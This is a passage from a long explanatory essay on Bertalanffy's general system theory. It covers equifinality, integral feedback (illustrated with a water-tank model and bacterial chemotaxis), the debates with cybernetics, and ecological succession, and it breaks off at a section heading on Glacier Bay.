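The first factor favours the final state with the lower energy *E*, as at equilibrium. The second contains *R*, the probability of the reverse journey when the drive runs backwards. This probability reflects how easily the system can cross the barriers on the way. The third contains *W*, the work that the system absorbs from the drive. The angle brackets mean an average over all journeys to that final state.

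If the first two factors equal 1, and the system always absorbs 3*kT* of work on the way to state 1 but only 1*kT* on the way to state 2, state 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as state 2. But the result depends on how the work varies as well as on its average. If the system absorbs either nothing or 6*kT* on the way to state 1, equally often, the average is still 3*kT*, but state 1 is now only about 0.73 times as likely as state 2. The third factor therefore favours states that the system reaches by reliably absorbing a lot of work. England proposes that a system that has absorbed and dissipated work in this way can come to look adapted to its drive. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) develops this idea, which differs from natural selection in not assuming that anything reproduces itself.

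The formula has limited predictive use because the second factor can cancel the third. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how likely the reverse of each route is, as well as how much work the system absorbs along the way. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial. The formula also compares different final states that a system can reach from one start, so it describes multifinality more than equifinality.

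Recent studies test dissipative adaptation in small quantum models. Goettems and colleagues calculated how a driven particle tunnels between two wells while it exchanges energy with a warm environment. They found that the probability of a single tunnelling event depends on the work associated with the particle being briefly spread over both wells, but not on work that only shifts the wells' energies. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) examines a model based on the molecules that capture light in photosynthesis, driven by pulses of a single photon. In many regimes, the system organises itself best when it absorbs the most work, as dissipative adaptation suggests, but in others it does so when it absorbs less.

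## Regulation by open-system dynamics versus regulation by feedback

Bertalanffy thought organisms regulate themselves in two ways. In primary regulation, many processes in an open system act on one another until they reach a steady state. His main example was the halved embryo that becomes a whole larva. In secondary regulation, the correction comes from a fixed arrangement of parts, usually a feedback loop. When a mammal's blood cools, for instance, centres in the brain turn up heat production, and the rising temperature turns it down again. Bertalanffy attributed primary regulation to equifinality and held that it comes first, both in the life of an individual and in evolution.

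Bertalanffy gave three criteria for feedback systems. These systems depend on arrangements already in place, such as the thermometer, wires and heater of a thermostat. Cause and effect run in one direction along a chain, and a loop carries the result back to the start. Feedback systems are also open to information but closed to matter and energy.

### A tank with a controller

The tank from the equifinality theorem shows what feedback can add. With an inflow of 10 litres a minute and a loss rate of 0.5 per minute, it settles at 20 litres whatever its starting level. If the drain widens and the loss rate doubles to 1 per minute, the level falls to 10 litres and stays there.

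Now let a controller adjust the inflow, *u*, according to the level:

dQ/dt = u − kQ

du/dt = g(20 − Q).

The controller keeps opening the tap while the level is below 20 litres and keeps closing it while the level is above. The constant *g* sets how fast it does so. Both rates of change are zero only when *Q* is 20 and *u* is 20*k*, so the loss rate affects the final inflow but not the final level. With *g* = 0.25, the two tanks respond to the wider drain as follows.

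| Minutes after the drain widens | Litres with a fixed inflow | Litres with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the inflow depends on the sum, or integral, of all past shortfalls. To raise the inflow from 10 to 20 litres a minute, the shortfall has to add up to 40 litre-minutes, for example 4 litres for 10 minutes. Once the level is back at 20 litres, the sum stops growing but remains, so the tap stays open. A controller that responded only to the present shortfall would be less exact. If it added one litre a minute for every missing litre, the level would settle at 15 litres, because some shortfall would have to remain to keep the extra water flowing.

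Integral feedback has limits too. If the gauge reads 2 litres too high, the level settles at 18 litres. If the tap cannot deliver more than 15 litres a minute, the level in the tank with the wider drain stops at 15 litres. A stronger controller, with *g* = 2.5, lets the level fall only to 15.8 litres, but the level then overshoots to about 21.5 litres before it settles.

### Three kinds of robustness

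Both tanks are equifinal, since each ends at 20 litres from any starting level as long as the drain stays the same. Only the tank with the controller returns to 20 litres after the drain widens. Equifinality is robustness to the initial state, which differs from robustness to a passing disturbance, such as losing a bucketful of water, or to a lasting change in conditions, such as a wider drain.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Schlögl's reactor, for example, recovers from small temporary disturbances in either of its two stable states, but it is not equifinal over its whole range. The sealed flask of A and B withstands one kind of lasting change, the addition of a catalyst, but it is not equifinal when the total varies.

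In Bertalanffy's growth equation, a lasting rise in the breakdown rate lowers the adult weight, although growth remains equifinal. A mammal, however, keeps nearly the same body temperature in summer and winter. Equifinality cannot explain this constancy, because the weather changes the conditions as well as the starting point. Bertalanffy was therefore right that feedback can do something a simple steady state does not.

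Whether a quantity belongs to the initial state or to the conditions depends partly on how the system is described. One could count the loss rate *k* as an element of the tank that never changes by itself, like the total in a sealed flask. When *k* varied, the level in the tank with a fixed inflow would then no longer be equifinal, but the level in the tank with the controller still would be.

### Whether the drain is already a feedback loop

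The tank without a controller also corrects itself, because a fuller tank drains faster. Its equation can even take the form

dQ/dt = 0.5(20 − Q),

as if a device compared the level with a target of 20 litres. In mathematical terms, the loss term −*kQ* is negative feedback. But 20 is only the ratio of the inflow to the loss rate here, so when the loss rate doubles, the "target" drops to 10. In the tank with the controller, 20 is a separate setting that does not depend on the drain.

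Bertalanffy's criteria separate the two tanks less well. The drain is as much a fixed arrangement as the gauge and the tap. In the tank with the controller, the level affects both the inflow and the outflow, so causes do not run along a single chain. That tank exchanges as much water as the other, and a house with a thermostat takes in fuel and gives off heat, so neither is closed to matter and energy. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, trace Bertalanffy's error about closure to a remark by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch about activity in "closed circuits". McCulloch meant loops of cause and effect, but Bertalanffy took him to mean systems that exchange no matter or energy.

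Robert Rosen made a more general objection in a review of Bertalanffy's 1968 book. He argued that the difference between feedback systems and other dynamical systems is only one of emphasis, because the same mathematics of stability covers both. Bertalanffy largely accepted this in an appendix to a later edition, noting, for example, that one can describe predators and prey either by differential equations or by feedback circuits. But he still thought that a free interplay of forces differs in practice from regulation by an imposed structure. Drack and Pouvreau consider the distinction useful, but think Rosen was right to soften it.

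Despite the objection, systems can still be distinguished more narrowly by which lasting changes leave the regulated value where it was. This depends on how the processes influence one another, and the same equations can describe a machine or a mixture of chemicals.

### Mechanization and the loss of repair

Von Bertalanffy thought that organisms become "mechanized" as they develop. In a young embryo, what a region becomes depends on its position in the whole, so the embryo can make up for damage. Later, each region can form only one organ. He saw the same trend in the nervous system, where certain parts become irreplaceable centres for particular reflexes, and in ant colonies, where differences in diet turn larvae into workers or soldiers. Specialised parts work more efficiently, but the whole loses some of its capacity for repair. He added that mechanization is never complete in a living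 organism.

Bertalanffy expressed mechanization mathematically through the coefficients that describe how strongly each element affects the others. As a system becomes mechanized, these coefficients shrink towards zero and the elements become independent.

Two tanks connected by a pipe show what is lost when parts become independent. Each has its own tap and drain and holds steady at 20 litres. The pipe carries water towards the emptier tank, at one litre a minute for every litre of difference. If one tap fails for good, the tanks settle at 12 and 8 litres. Without the pipe, one would stay at 20 and the other would run dry. However, even unconnected tanks would each recover after losing a bucketful of water. Independence therefore stops one part from compensating for another. It does not end all regulation, although Bertalanffy's account suggests that it does.

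The mathematics also conflicts with Bertalanffy's claim that mechanization produces feedback loops. A controller works only because the level affects the tap and the tap affects the level, so it would stop working if the coefficients for these effects shrank to zero. He used "mechanization" for both the growth of feedback, which adds connections between parts, and specialisation, which removes them.

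The claim that free interaction always comes first also has exceptions. In comb jelly embryos, for example, some of the fixed arrangements exist almost from the start.

### The dispute with cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and made feedback its central idea in a 1948 book. According to Drack and Pouvreau, Bertalanffy published one of the first detailed criticisms of cybernetics in 1951. He complained that it had refined the old picture of the organism as a machine instead of replacing it.

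Von Bertalanffy's best argument was that a machine consists of lasting parts, whereas an organism keeps breaking down and rebuilding its own. He estimated that the proteins of the human body turn over in not much more than a hundred days. A feedback loop made of such material can last only if other processes keep renewing it, so an explanation of regulation cannot take the loop's parts for granted. But the argument does not show that renewal works without feedback, since a cell can use feedback to control how much of each protein it makes.

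Wiener could reply in several ways. Drack and Pouvreau point out that he, too, described the organism as a continuous flux and understood that it must exchange energy with its surroundings. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth defended the comparison with machines on methodological grounds, because they believed that only the methods suited to machines were fruitful for studying behaviour. Feedback also helped explain certain disorders. When a person reaches for a pencil, the nervous system corrects the movement according to the distance that remains. After some injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, the hand swings back and forth, much as the water level does when the controller is too strong.

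The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took a position between the two sides. He said feedback exists wherever two parts affect each other. By this definition, even Bertalanffy's three-substance model of metabolism contains feedback, because the first substance turns into the second and the second turns back into the first. Ashby added that the concept is of little use once a system has many cross-connections, and that one then has to study the system as a whole, as Bertalanffy had long argued.

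Ashby also described cybernetics as the study of systems open to energy but closed to information, the reverse of Bertalanffy's third criterion. They disagreed largely about where to draw the system's boundary. Ashby treated the organism and its environment together as one system, so no information came from outside it, while Bertalanffy considered the regulating device alone.

Ashby's homeostat, an electromagnetic machine that he built in 1948, weakened the complaint that feedback machines have a rigid structure. If an installer connects the tank's controller backwards, so that it closes the tap when the level is low, a small shortfall grows until the tank is empty. The homeostat could recover from this kind of fault by trial and error. When one of its essential quantities left the permitted range, the machine switched to another internal setting, and it kept switching until the quantities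 stayed within range. The builder still had to provide the settings, so the machine did not develop new parts as an embryo does. Bertalanffy objected that Ashby's approach left out systems that differentiate into more complex ones.

In 1956 Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which states that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, holding the tank at 20 litres with loss rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 per minute requires inflows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 litres a minute. A tap with two settings can hold that level for at most two of the four loss rates. Drack and Pouvreau regard the law as the kind of exact, general principle that Bertalanffy had hoped systems research would find. In a late-1970s survey of systems researchers, Ashby was named as an influence about twice as often as Bertalanffy.

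### Exact adaptation in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, rises, the bacterium tumbles less often and so keeps swimming for longer in the same direction. This behaviour is called chemotaxis. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value over the next few minutes. This return, called adaptation, keeps the cell sensitive to further changes over a wide range of concentrations.

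The cell detects the attractant with receptors that switch between an active and an inactive state. Active receptors trigger tumbling, and the attractant makes receptors less likely to be active. One enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active. Another, CheB, removes the tags. Earlier models explained adaptation by assuming precisely matched reaction rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that adaptation could arise without this matching if CheB acts only on active receptors.

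In their simplest version, CheR works at a constant rate *V*_R. If *m* is the number of tagged receptors and *A* is the total activity, then

dm/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K + A),

where *V*_B is CheB's maximum rate and *K* is a constant. At the steady state,

A = K V_R/(V_B − V_R),

which does not contain the concentration of the attractant. With *K* = 10, *V*_R = 1 and *V*_B = 3, the activity always returns to 5. If an attractant lowers it to 2, CheR adds tags at a rate of 1 while CheB removes them at only 0.5, so tags accumulate until the activity recovers.

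In the equation, tags accumulate at a rate that depends on the activity but not on how many tags there are already, just as the tank's controller opens the tap at a rate that depends only on the water level. Yi, Huang and colleagues identified this engineering principle in the bacterial network in 2000, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) explains that the methyl groups store the integral.

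Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller computer model with nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They created 6,157 altered versions by changing these values at random, added attractant to each and measured how closely the activity returned to its earlier level. When they changed every value by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Changing most of the rate constants one at a time, even by several orders of magnitude, had little effect on how closely the activity returned. The adaptation time, about ten minutes in the original model, varied considerably.

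Two years later, in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction in living cells by systematically varying the concentrations of the network's proteins. Adaptation remained precise, but the steady tumbling behaviour and the adaptation time changed greatly. The simple formula shows how this can happen. Doubling *V*_R raises the steady activity from 5 to 20, but the activity still returns to 20 whatever the concentration of attractant. If *V*_R and *V*_B both double, the activity stays at 5, which fits the finding that cells can still navigate when experimenters raise all the chemotaxis proteins together by up to 6.6 times.

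The network does not fit either of Bertalanffy's categories. It is an interplay of reactions in an open system, which should make it a case of primary regulation, but it is also a feedback loop that measures an error and corrects it. He gave nerves and hormones as examples of the more elaborate feedback that came with evolution, and the network needs neither. Its target is a ratio of reaction rates, as in the tank without a controller, and is not stored separately from the bacterium's chemistry. The target stays the same when the attractant changes, but some changes in the enzymes that set it can shift it.

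### Imperfect integrators

Hormonal feedback can also be integral. In mammals, the kidneys make the active form of vitamin D3 at a rate that depends on parathyroid hormone. Active vitamin D3, itself a hormone, increases the absorption of calcium from food. Together, the two hormones keep blood calcium nearly constant.

A molecule can store an integral exactly only if its quantity does not affect how fast it accumulates. This is difficult in a cell because the more of a molecule there is, the more of it usually breaks down each minute. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations*, the usual solution is for the molecule to break down at a constant rate, as it does when the enzyme that destroys it is working at full capacity.

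The tank adapts imperfectly if it falls short of this. Suppose the tap slowly closes by itself, losing 1 per cent of its flow each minute. With *g* = 0.25, the level settles at 19.6 litres with the narrow drain and 19.2 with the wide one, so adaptation is almost perfect. If the tap loses 10 per cent a minute, the levels are 16.7 and 14.3. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

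Bioengineers have also built integral controllers. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) presented a general design in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2022) combined negative feedback with weak positive feedback in *Synthetic robust perfect adaptation achieved by negative feedback coupling*. In the tank, such a combination could work by opening the tap in proportion to its present flow, at exactly the rate that cancels the leak.

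Even a perfect integrator guarantees a return to the target only if conditions stop changing. Suppose someone removes water from the tank at a rate that grows by one litre a minute every minute. The tap has to keep opening wider to keep up, and it does so only while the level is below the target, so the level stays at 16 litres. Bacteria face a similar difficulty because their own swimming keeps changing the concentration around them. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a navigating cell can therefore operate away from its resting state, and that its performance may also depend on how fast it adapts.

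## What general system theory set out to do

General system theory, as von Bertalanffy defined it, formulates principles that hold for systems in general, whatever their elements and the forces between them. He had noticed that systems with no parts in common can follow the same equations, and he thought such similarities deserved a science of their own. An example found decades later is integral feedback, whose equations describe both a bacterium's methylating enzymes and an engineer's flow controller. He compared general system theory to probability theory, a purely mathematical discipline that applies to thermodynamics, genetics and life insurance because all three deal with chance events.

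Bertalanffy first presented general system theory in 1937, in a philosophy seminar at the University of Chicago. Theory had such a bad reputation among biologists at the time that he left his drafts unpublished. A German philosophy journal had his 1945 paper in proof when the war destroyed the issue.

### The five aims

The mathematician Warren Weaver argued in 1948 that classical science could handle problems with very few variables, such as a planet's orbit around the sun, and problems with a vast number of disorganised parts, such as the molecules of a gas. Organisms and societies fall in between, because they have many parts that interact in an organised way. Bertalanffy thought that biologists, psychologists and economists were each inventing tools to study such systems without knowing of one another's work.

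Bertalanffy listed five aims. The first two are claims about what was already happening in science, that the natural and social sciences were growing together and that a general theory of systems was at the centre of this movement. The other three describe what the theory should achieve. It should help fields outside physics become exact, bring the sciences closer to unity by supplying principles that run through all of them, and make scientific education less fragmented.

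Bertalanffy looked for the unity of science in isomorphism, the recurrence of laws of the same mathematical form at different levels of reality. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap instead held that science is unified because scientists can ultimately express every scientific statement in the language of physics. Bertalanffy left open whether biology reduces to physics. He also cited a 1949 paper by four American scientists who wanted universities to train "scientific generalists", people able to work on the problems that arise when specialists' work has to be combined into a whole.

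### What follows from the definition

Bertalanffy defined a system as a complex of interacting elements. Elements interact if they behave differently in one set of relations than in another. Three separate electrical conductors, for example, each hold a charge that one can measure independently, but once wires connect them, the charge on each depends on the whole arrangement. In mathematical terms, if *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ are measures of the elements, then

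dQᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

for every element *i*. The rate of change of each element may depend on all of them. Bertalanffy admitted that these equations leave out spatial differences and any direct influence of the past, and he chose them as an illustration, not as the most general definition possible.

With a single element, there is one equation, d*Q*/d*t* = *f*(*Q*). Mathematicians can write most smooth functions as a sum of powers, called a Taylor series:

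dQ/dt = a₀ + a₁Q + a₂Q² + …

If new elements come only from existing ones, as with rabbits, nothing can grow from zero, so *a*₀ must be zero. Keeping only the next term gives d*Q*/d*t* = *a*₁*Q*, whose solution is exponential:

Q(t) = Q₀e^(a₁t).

Bertalanffy applied this law to compound interest, unrestricted populations and the number of publications on the fruit fly *Drosophila*. When *a*₁ is negative, the law describes radioactive decay, the killing of bacteria by poison and the loss of body substance during starvation.

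Keeping the squared term as well gives d*Q*/d*t* = *a*₁*Q* + *a*₂*Q*². If *a*₁ is positive and *a*₂ negative, growth slows and stops at *K* = −*a*₁/*a*₂. The solution is the logistic curve,

Q(t) = K/(1 + (K/Q₀ − 1)e^(−a₁t)).

Bertalanffy found this curve in human populations with limited resources, in chemical reactions whose product speeds up its own formation, and in railway networks, where existing lines create traffic that requires more lines until the country has enough. With *a*₁ = 0.5 and *a*₂ = −0.005, *K* is 100.

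| Time | Exponential, from 10 | Logistic, from 10 | Logistic, from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 2 | 27 | 23 | 114 |
| 5 | 122 | 58 | 103 |
| 10 | 1,484 | 94 | 100 |

Keeping *a*₀ and a negative *a*₁ in the same expansion also gives the tank's equation. The constant term *a*₀ is not zero because water enters the tank even when it is empty.

Bertalanffy concluded that one can reach certain laws of nature "in a purely formal way", without experience of the things they govern. For exponential growth this is nearly right. While *Q* is small, its higher powers are much smaller, so almost any population without immigration grows or shrinks exponentially at first. But the logistic limit lies where *Q* is no longer small. A further term of −0.0001*Q*³ would slow growth by only about 2 per cent at *Q* = 10, but it would cut the limit from 100 to 50. Only observation can determine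 whether such a term exists. Bertalanffy's own equation for body weight doesn't fit the scheme, because *w*^(2/3) has no Taylor series around zero.

He also derived a law for two elements. If both grow exponentially, at rates *a* and *b*, one varies as a power of the other, with exponent *a*/*b*. This is the law of relative growth that he used for organs. With the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, he applied it to the growth of cities relative to the rural population. He also saw it in Pareto's law, according to which the number of people with a given income varies as a power of that income. The derivation doesn't explain Pareto's law, which shares only the formula, because an income and the number of people who earn it are not two parts growing side by side, as a city and its countryside are.

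### Analogy, homology and explanation

Bertalanffy knew that loose comparisons could discredit the theory, and he distinguished three levels of scientific description. An analogy is a superficial likeness between things whose causes and laws both differ, such as a growing organism and a growing crystal. He considered analogies scientifically worthless. In a homology, the causes differ but the laws have the same form. For example, physicists once described heat as a fluid, and their equations for heat flow were correct even though no such fluid exists. An explanation gives the specific conditions and laws for a particular object, replacing the general functions *f* with definite ones.

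The circuit that illustrated minimum entropy production is homologous to the tank. If its capacitor has a capacitance of 1 farad, its voltage obeys d*U*/d*t* = 6 − 1.5*U*, which is also the equation of a tank with an inflow of 6 and a loss rate of 1.5. Both settle at 4. The same solution applies to both, and engineers used this fact to build analogue computers, in which voltages stand in for other quantities. Klir (1972), in *Trends in General Systems Theory*, describes isomorphism as an equivalence relation. Every system is isomorphic to itself, isomorphism between two systems holds in both directions, and two systems isomorphic to a third are isomorphic to each other. Systems therefore fall into separate classes, and a result about the form that members of a class share holds for all of them.

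Bertalanffy gave three reasons why laws of the same form recur. First, people know only a few simple mathematical expressions and use them repeatedly. Second, the world is orderly enough for these expressions to fit. Third, the laws describe systems, so principles that hold for all systems apply in each case. The theory depends on the third reason, but his definition of a system makes it weak, since nearly anything that changes satisfies some set of simultaneous equations. A population and a railway network follow similar curves because each promotes its own growth and then runs short of something, which is a more specific likeness than both being systems.

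Bertalanffy conceded that the theory often gives only what the economist Friedrich Hayek called "explanation in principle". He gave the example of economics professors, who can explain how markets work but cannot predict the price of a particular share on a particular day. He thought such an explanation can develop into a theory like those of physics once scientists can measure the constants.

### Why equifinality was a leading example

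Equifinality suited this programme well. Driesch had treated the recovery of a halved embryo as evidence of a non-physical factor. Bertalanffy's theorem depends only on the form of the equations and the existence of a steady state. If the theorem holds, any system of the right form, whether a tank or an animal, reaches the same end from different beginnings. Bertalanffy could not trace the steps from egg to larva and said that nobody could, but his explanation in principle was enough to answer Driesch's claim that no physical system could behave in this way.

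In *The History and Status of General Systems Theory* (1972), von Bertalanffy defended the open system as the right general model because closed systems are a special case of it, with equations that add constraints such as the conservation of mass. But the general equations also cover closed systems that lack equifinality, so their form alone cannot guarantee it.

Systems with isomorphic equations can still differ in whether they are equifinal. Extra material at the start changes the final state of the sealed flask of A and B but not that of the tank, because the flask's contents determine one of the constants in its equations. One therefore has to know what determines the constants before applying equifinality from one field to another.

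### The Society for General Systems Research

In 1953 the economist Kenneth Boulding wrote to Bertalanffy that he had reached much the same conclusions through the social sciences. The following year both were at the new Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto, California, with the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport and the physiologist Ralph Gerard. Hammond's history of the group, *The Science of Synthesis* (2003), counts James Grier Miller as a fifth founder. The Ford Foundation funded the centre, where social scientists were working on "problems of organization". O'Neil argues in *Thinking in systems* (2025) that Bertalanffy and Boulding won its support by promising to solve these problems and unify the social sciences.

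In December 1954 about seventy people met in Berkeley to form what is now the International Society for the Systems Sciences (ISSS). According to ISSS's *History*, it began as the Society for the Advancement of General Systems Theory. A year later it became the Society for General Systems Research, a name that Bertalanffy called less pretentious. ISSS's *Historical Meetings* lists the themes of the next two meetings as entropy and "systems under stress". The society's founding aims were to study isomorphic laws and help to transfer them between fields, encourage models in fields that had none, reduce duplicated work, and improve communication among specialists.

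In *General Systems Theory*, Boulding (1956) described the project more cautiously than Bertalanffy did. He placed it between mathematics, which has no particular content, and the separate sciences, each of which covers only its own part of the world. He rejected a theory of practically everything because "we always pay for generality by sacrificing content". A modest version would find models that apply in at least two fields. A more ambitious one would arrange theories in a "system of systems" whose gaps might guide research, as gaps in the periodic table had guided the search for unknown elements. In the meantime, he hoped the project would give specialists "generalized ears", so that an economist could recognise when a physicist had something useful to say.

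Boulding suggested two approaches. Researchers could pick out phenomena that occur in many fields, such as populations, growth and communication, and build models of each. Or they could rank systems by complexity, starting with static frameworks, then "clockworks" with predetermined motions, then thermostats. Boulding classed simple systems that settle to an equilibrium as clockworks. By that criterion, the tank is a clockwork, although it is an open system. It ranks one level below the thermostat, whose set temperature is not determined by its equations alone.

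Gerard was interested in how far principles apply across levels of organisation. He called animal communities and human societies "epiorganisms", which led Bertalanffy to ask which principles the levels share and which become fallacies when transferred between them. Rapoport worked on the mathematics of isomorphism and edited the society's yearbook. He was also one of the society's sharper critics. In 1956 he observed that the sound work in cybernetics was confined to engineering or rather trivial applications, and that the ambitious formulations remained vague.

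### Mathematical successors

By 1972 Klir was describing general systems theory as a collection of concepts and methods that included several formal theories. The most abstract came from the engineer Mihajlo Mesarović, who defined a system as any relation between sets and added axioms for more specific kinds of system. For the tank, the relation pairs each possible history of the inflow with all the histories of the water level that could accompany it. Each inflow history is paired with many level histories because the tank could have started at any level. The tank is equifinal because all the level histories paired with the same steady inflow converge.

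Such a definition covers almost everything, and a theory that lets every element affect every other soon becomes unusable. Klir illustrated this with Hans Bremermann's estimate that no computer can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process at most 10⁹³ bits. Finding the cheapest circuit that turns eight yes-or-no inputs into eight outputs could mean examining about 10¹⁵⁵ possibilities. Klir agreed with Ashby that the future lay in systems with many connections but far fewer than the maximum.

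The most productive theories do restrict the connections or the form of the equations. Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when inputs can steer a linear system to any desired state, and when the system's state can be determined from its outputs. His results apply to circuits and aircraft alike, but they came from control engineering. In 1962 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh credited Bertalanffy with seeing the unity of system concepts early, but noted a wide gap between Bertalanffy's mostly qualitative school and theorists trained in the exact sciences. Chemical reaction network theory comes even closer to what Bertalanffy hoped for. The global attractor theorem, proved in 2026, derives convergence from a network's structure and a balance of flows, whatever the substances are.

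### Systems biology and category theory

In the late 1920s Bertalanffy wrote that the chief task of biology was to discover the laws of biological systems. Mesarović used the term "systems biology" in 1968, and the field grew quickly after 2000, when biologists had long lists of parts from genome sequencing but little idea of how the parts worked together. It has mostly produced detailed models of particular cells. Bertalanffy knew an early example, Benno Hess's computer model, which used more than 100 nonlinear equations to describe the fourteen steps by which cells break down sugar. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated a whole bacterium with 525 genes by linking 28 separate models. In Bertalanffy's terms these models are explanations. The discovery of integral feedback in bacterial chemotaxis is a homology, and it was useful because biologists could apply a principle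 that engineers already understood.

Bertalanffy also wanted a mathematics in which relations, rather than quantities, are fundamental. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane published one, category theory, in 1945, the year of Bertalanffy's first paper on general system theory. Category theory describes objects through the maps between them and the ways these maps combine. Robert Rosen applied it to organisms in 1958, representing metabolism and repair as maps.

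More recent work uses category theory to build large systems from open parts. In 2017 John Baez and Blake Pollard showed how to join open reaction networks at their boundaries and find the steady states of the whole from those of the parts. For example, if 10 litres of water a minute enter the first of two tanks in a row, the first tank passes on 10 litres a minute in a steady state. If the second tank has a loss rate of 0.5 per minute, it then holds 20 litres, whatever the first tank's loss rate. In 2025 Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers proposed a common framework for such theories, in which one specifies the systems, their interfaces, the ways of connecting them and the maps between them.

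Baez and Pollard's method finds every steady state, stable or not. For Schlögl's reactor it would list the levels 1, 2 and 3, but not show that the reactor never settles at 2 after a disturbance, or which starting amounts lead to 1 and which to 3. Equifinality depends on this information, so a complete list of steady states is not enough to establish it.

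## Ecological succession toward a climax community as a test

Plant ecologists were arguing over a claim of equifinality more than twenty years before Bertalanffy defined the word. When a glacier retreats or a farmer abandons a field, plants colonise the open ground, and other species gradually replace them. Ecologists call this process succession and the lasting community at its end a climax. In 1916 the American ecologist Frederic Clements argued that each climate has a single climax, which succession eventually reaches whatever kind of ground it starts on.

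Clements attributed the convergence to the way plants change the places where they grow. A pond slowly fills with silt and dead plants until sedges, then shrubs and finally trees can root in it. On bare rock, lichens and mosses trap dust and leave humus, and the deepening soil holds more water. The wet site becomes drier and the dry site moister, so in a forest climate both develop the same forest. Clements regarded such a community as an organism, with the climax as its adult form.

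In Bertalanffy's terms, the ground and its first plants are the initial state, and the climate is a lasting condition. Soil is harder to classify. Clements counted it as part of the initial state because plants transform it, and he expected its influence to fade. But if some soils resist this transformation, they are lasting conditions, like the loss rate of a tank. A region with several soils can therefore have several climaxes without violating equifinality.

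### Bertalanffy's two remarks about forests

In a 1962 survey that he reprinted in *General System Theory*, von Bertalanffy cited succession as an application of the open-system idea. The American ecologist Robert Whittaker had described it in those terms in 1953. Similar climax communities can develop from different initial vegetation, which Bertalanffy called "a striking example of equifinality". He thought the final state depended even less on the starting conditions and the path taken to it than it does in an individual organism.

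In the papers that introduced general system theory, von Bertalanffy gave the comparison of a forest to an organism as an example of a bad one. He called it a mere analogy because a plant association lacks the unity of an organism.

The two remarks are compatible, since a forest can obey a law of the same form as an organism without being an organism. Bertalanffy mentioned a 1959 analysis in which Bernard Patten treated the climax as a steady state in the production of biomass. Suppose a forest adds 5 tonnes of wood per hectare each year and loses 2 per cent of its standing wood. The tank equation applies again, and the forest approaches 250 tonnes per hectare however much wood was left after a storm or logging. But this result depends on the rates being the same for every mixture of trees, and the calculation cannot predict which species will be present.

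The English ecologist Arthur Tansley had seen the same convergence as one of the ways in which vegetation differs from an organism, whereas Bertalanffy saw it as a property the two share. In *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, Tansley (1935) noted that mature vegetation can develop from totally opposed beginnings, in water or on dry ground, and called this completely alien to the development of a plant or animal. An animal normally starts from one kind of egg, and its embryo shows equifinality mainly when an experimenter cuts it up.

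### What Gleason, Tansley and Whittaker left of the claim

In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, Henry Gleason (1926) questioned whether vegetation converges at all. He argued that the vegetation of a place results from the seeds that happen to arrive and from a fluctuating environment. He imagined a series of identical pools dug in farmland, far from any marsh. Wind brings cattail seeds to one, birds carry other water plants to the rest, and after three or four years each pool looks different. As the pools silt up, one that receives willow seeds becomes a willow thicket, and one that receives no shrub seeds may become a meadow.

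The pools were a thought experiment, but Gleason also pointed to real places. He wrote that the Andes of southern Chile and the Cascade Mountains of Oregon have closely matching environments but entirely different plants.

Gleason thought that seeds keep arriving, so every community tends to gather all the neighbourhood species that can live there. *H.A. Gleason and the Individualistic Hypothesis Revisited* (2002) argues that ecologists have often misread him as saying that a community is a random collection of species. Gleason described how beech and maple forest in northern Michigan returns after felling and fire, but added that it might not if loggers had cut all the forest near enough to supply seed. His account therefore allows sites to converge if they have the same environment, the same supply of seeds and enough time.

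Tansley objected to the single climax because he thought an unusual soil, a steep slope, grazing, repeated fires or regular mowing could each maintain its own lasting vegetation within one climate. John Phillips, a follower of Clements who worked in Africa, replied that such vegetation is either a delayed stage on the way to the climax or a variation of it. Tansley conceded that Phillips might be right in particular cases, but saw no evidence that all such vegetation was on its way to the climax. In 1930 the Swedish botanist Einar Du Rietz had described strong evidence against the idea that such vegetation was only delayed. Two soils formed from different rocks, on level ground in the same climate, still carried contrasting vegetation, although succession there had gone on undisturbed since the Tertiary period, which ended more than two million years ago.

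Whittaker went further and removed the boundaries between climaxes. In the Great Smoky Mountains, he found that most species had their own distributions, as Gleason's view implied. He had expected groups of species adapted to one another, whose numbers would rise and fall together along a mountainside. In his 1953 theory, the climax is still a steady state, but it is local, and its composition shifts gradually with moisture, altitude and soil. Two sites with the same conditions should still reach the same state. Bertalanffy thus took his ecological example from a theory that no longer included a single regional climax.

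### Two centuries of new ground at Glacier Bay

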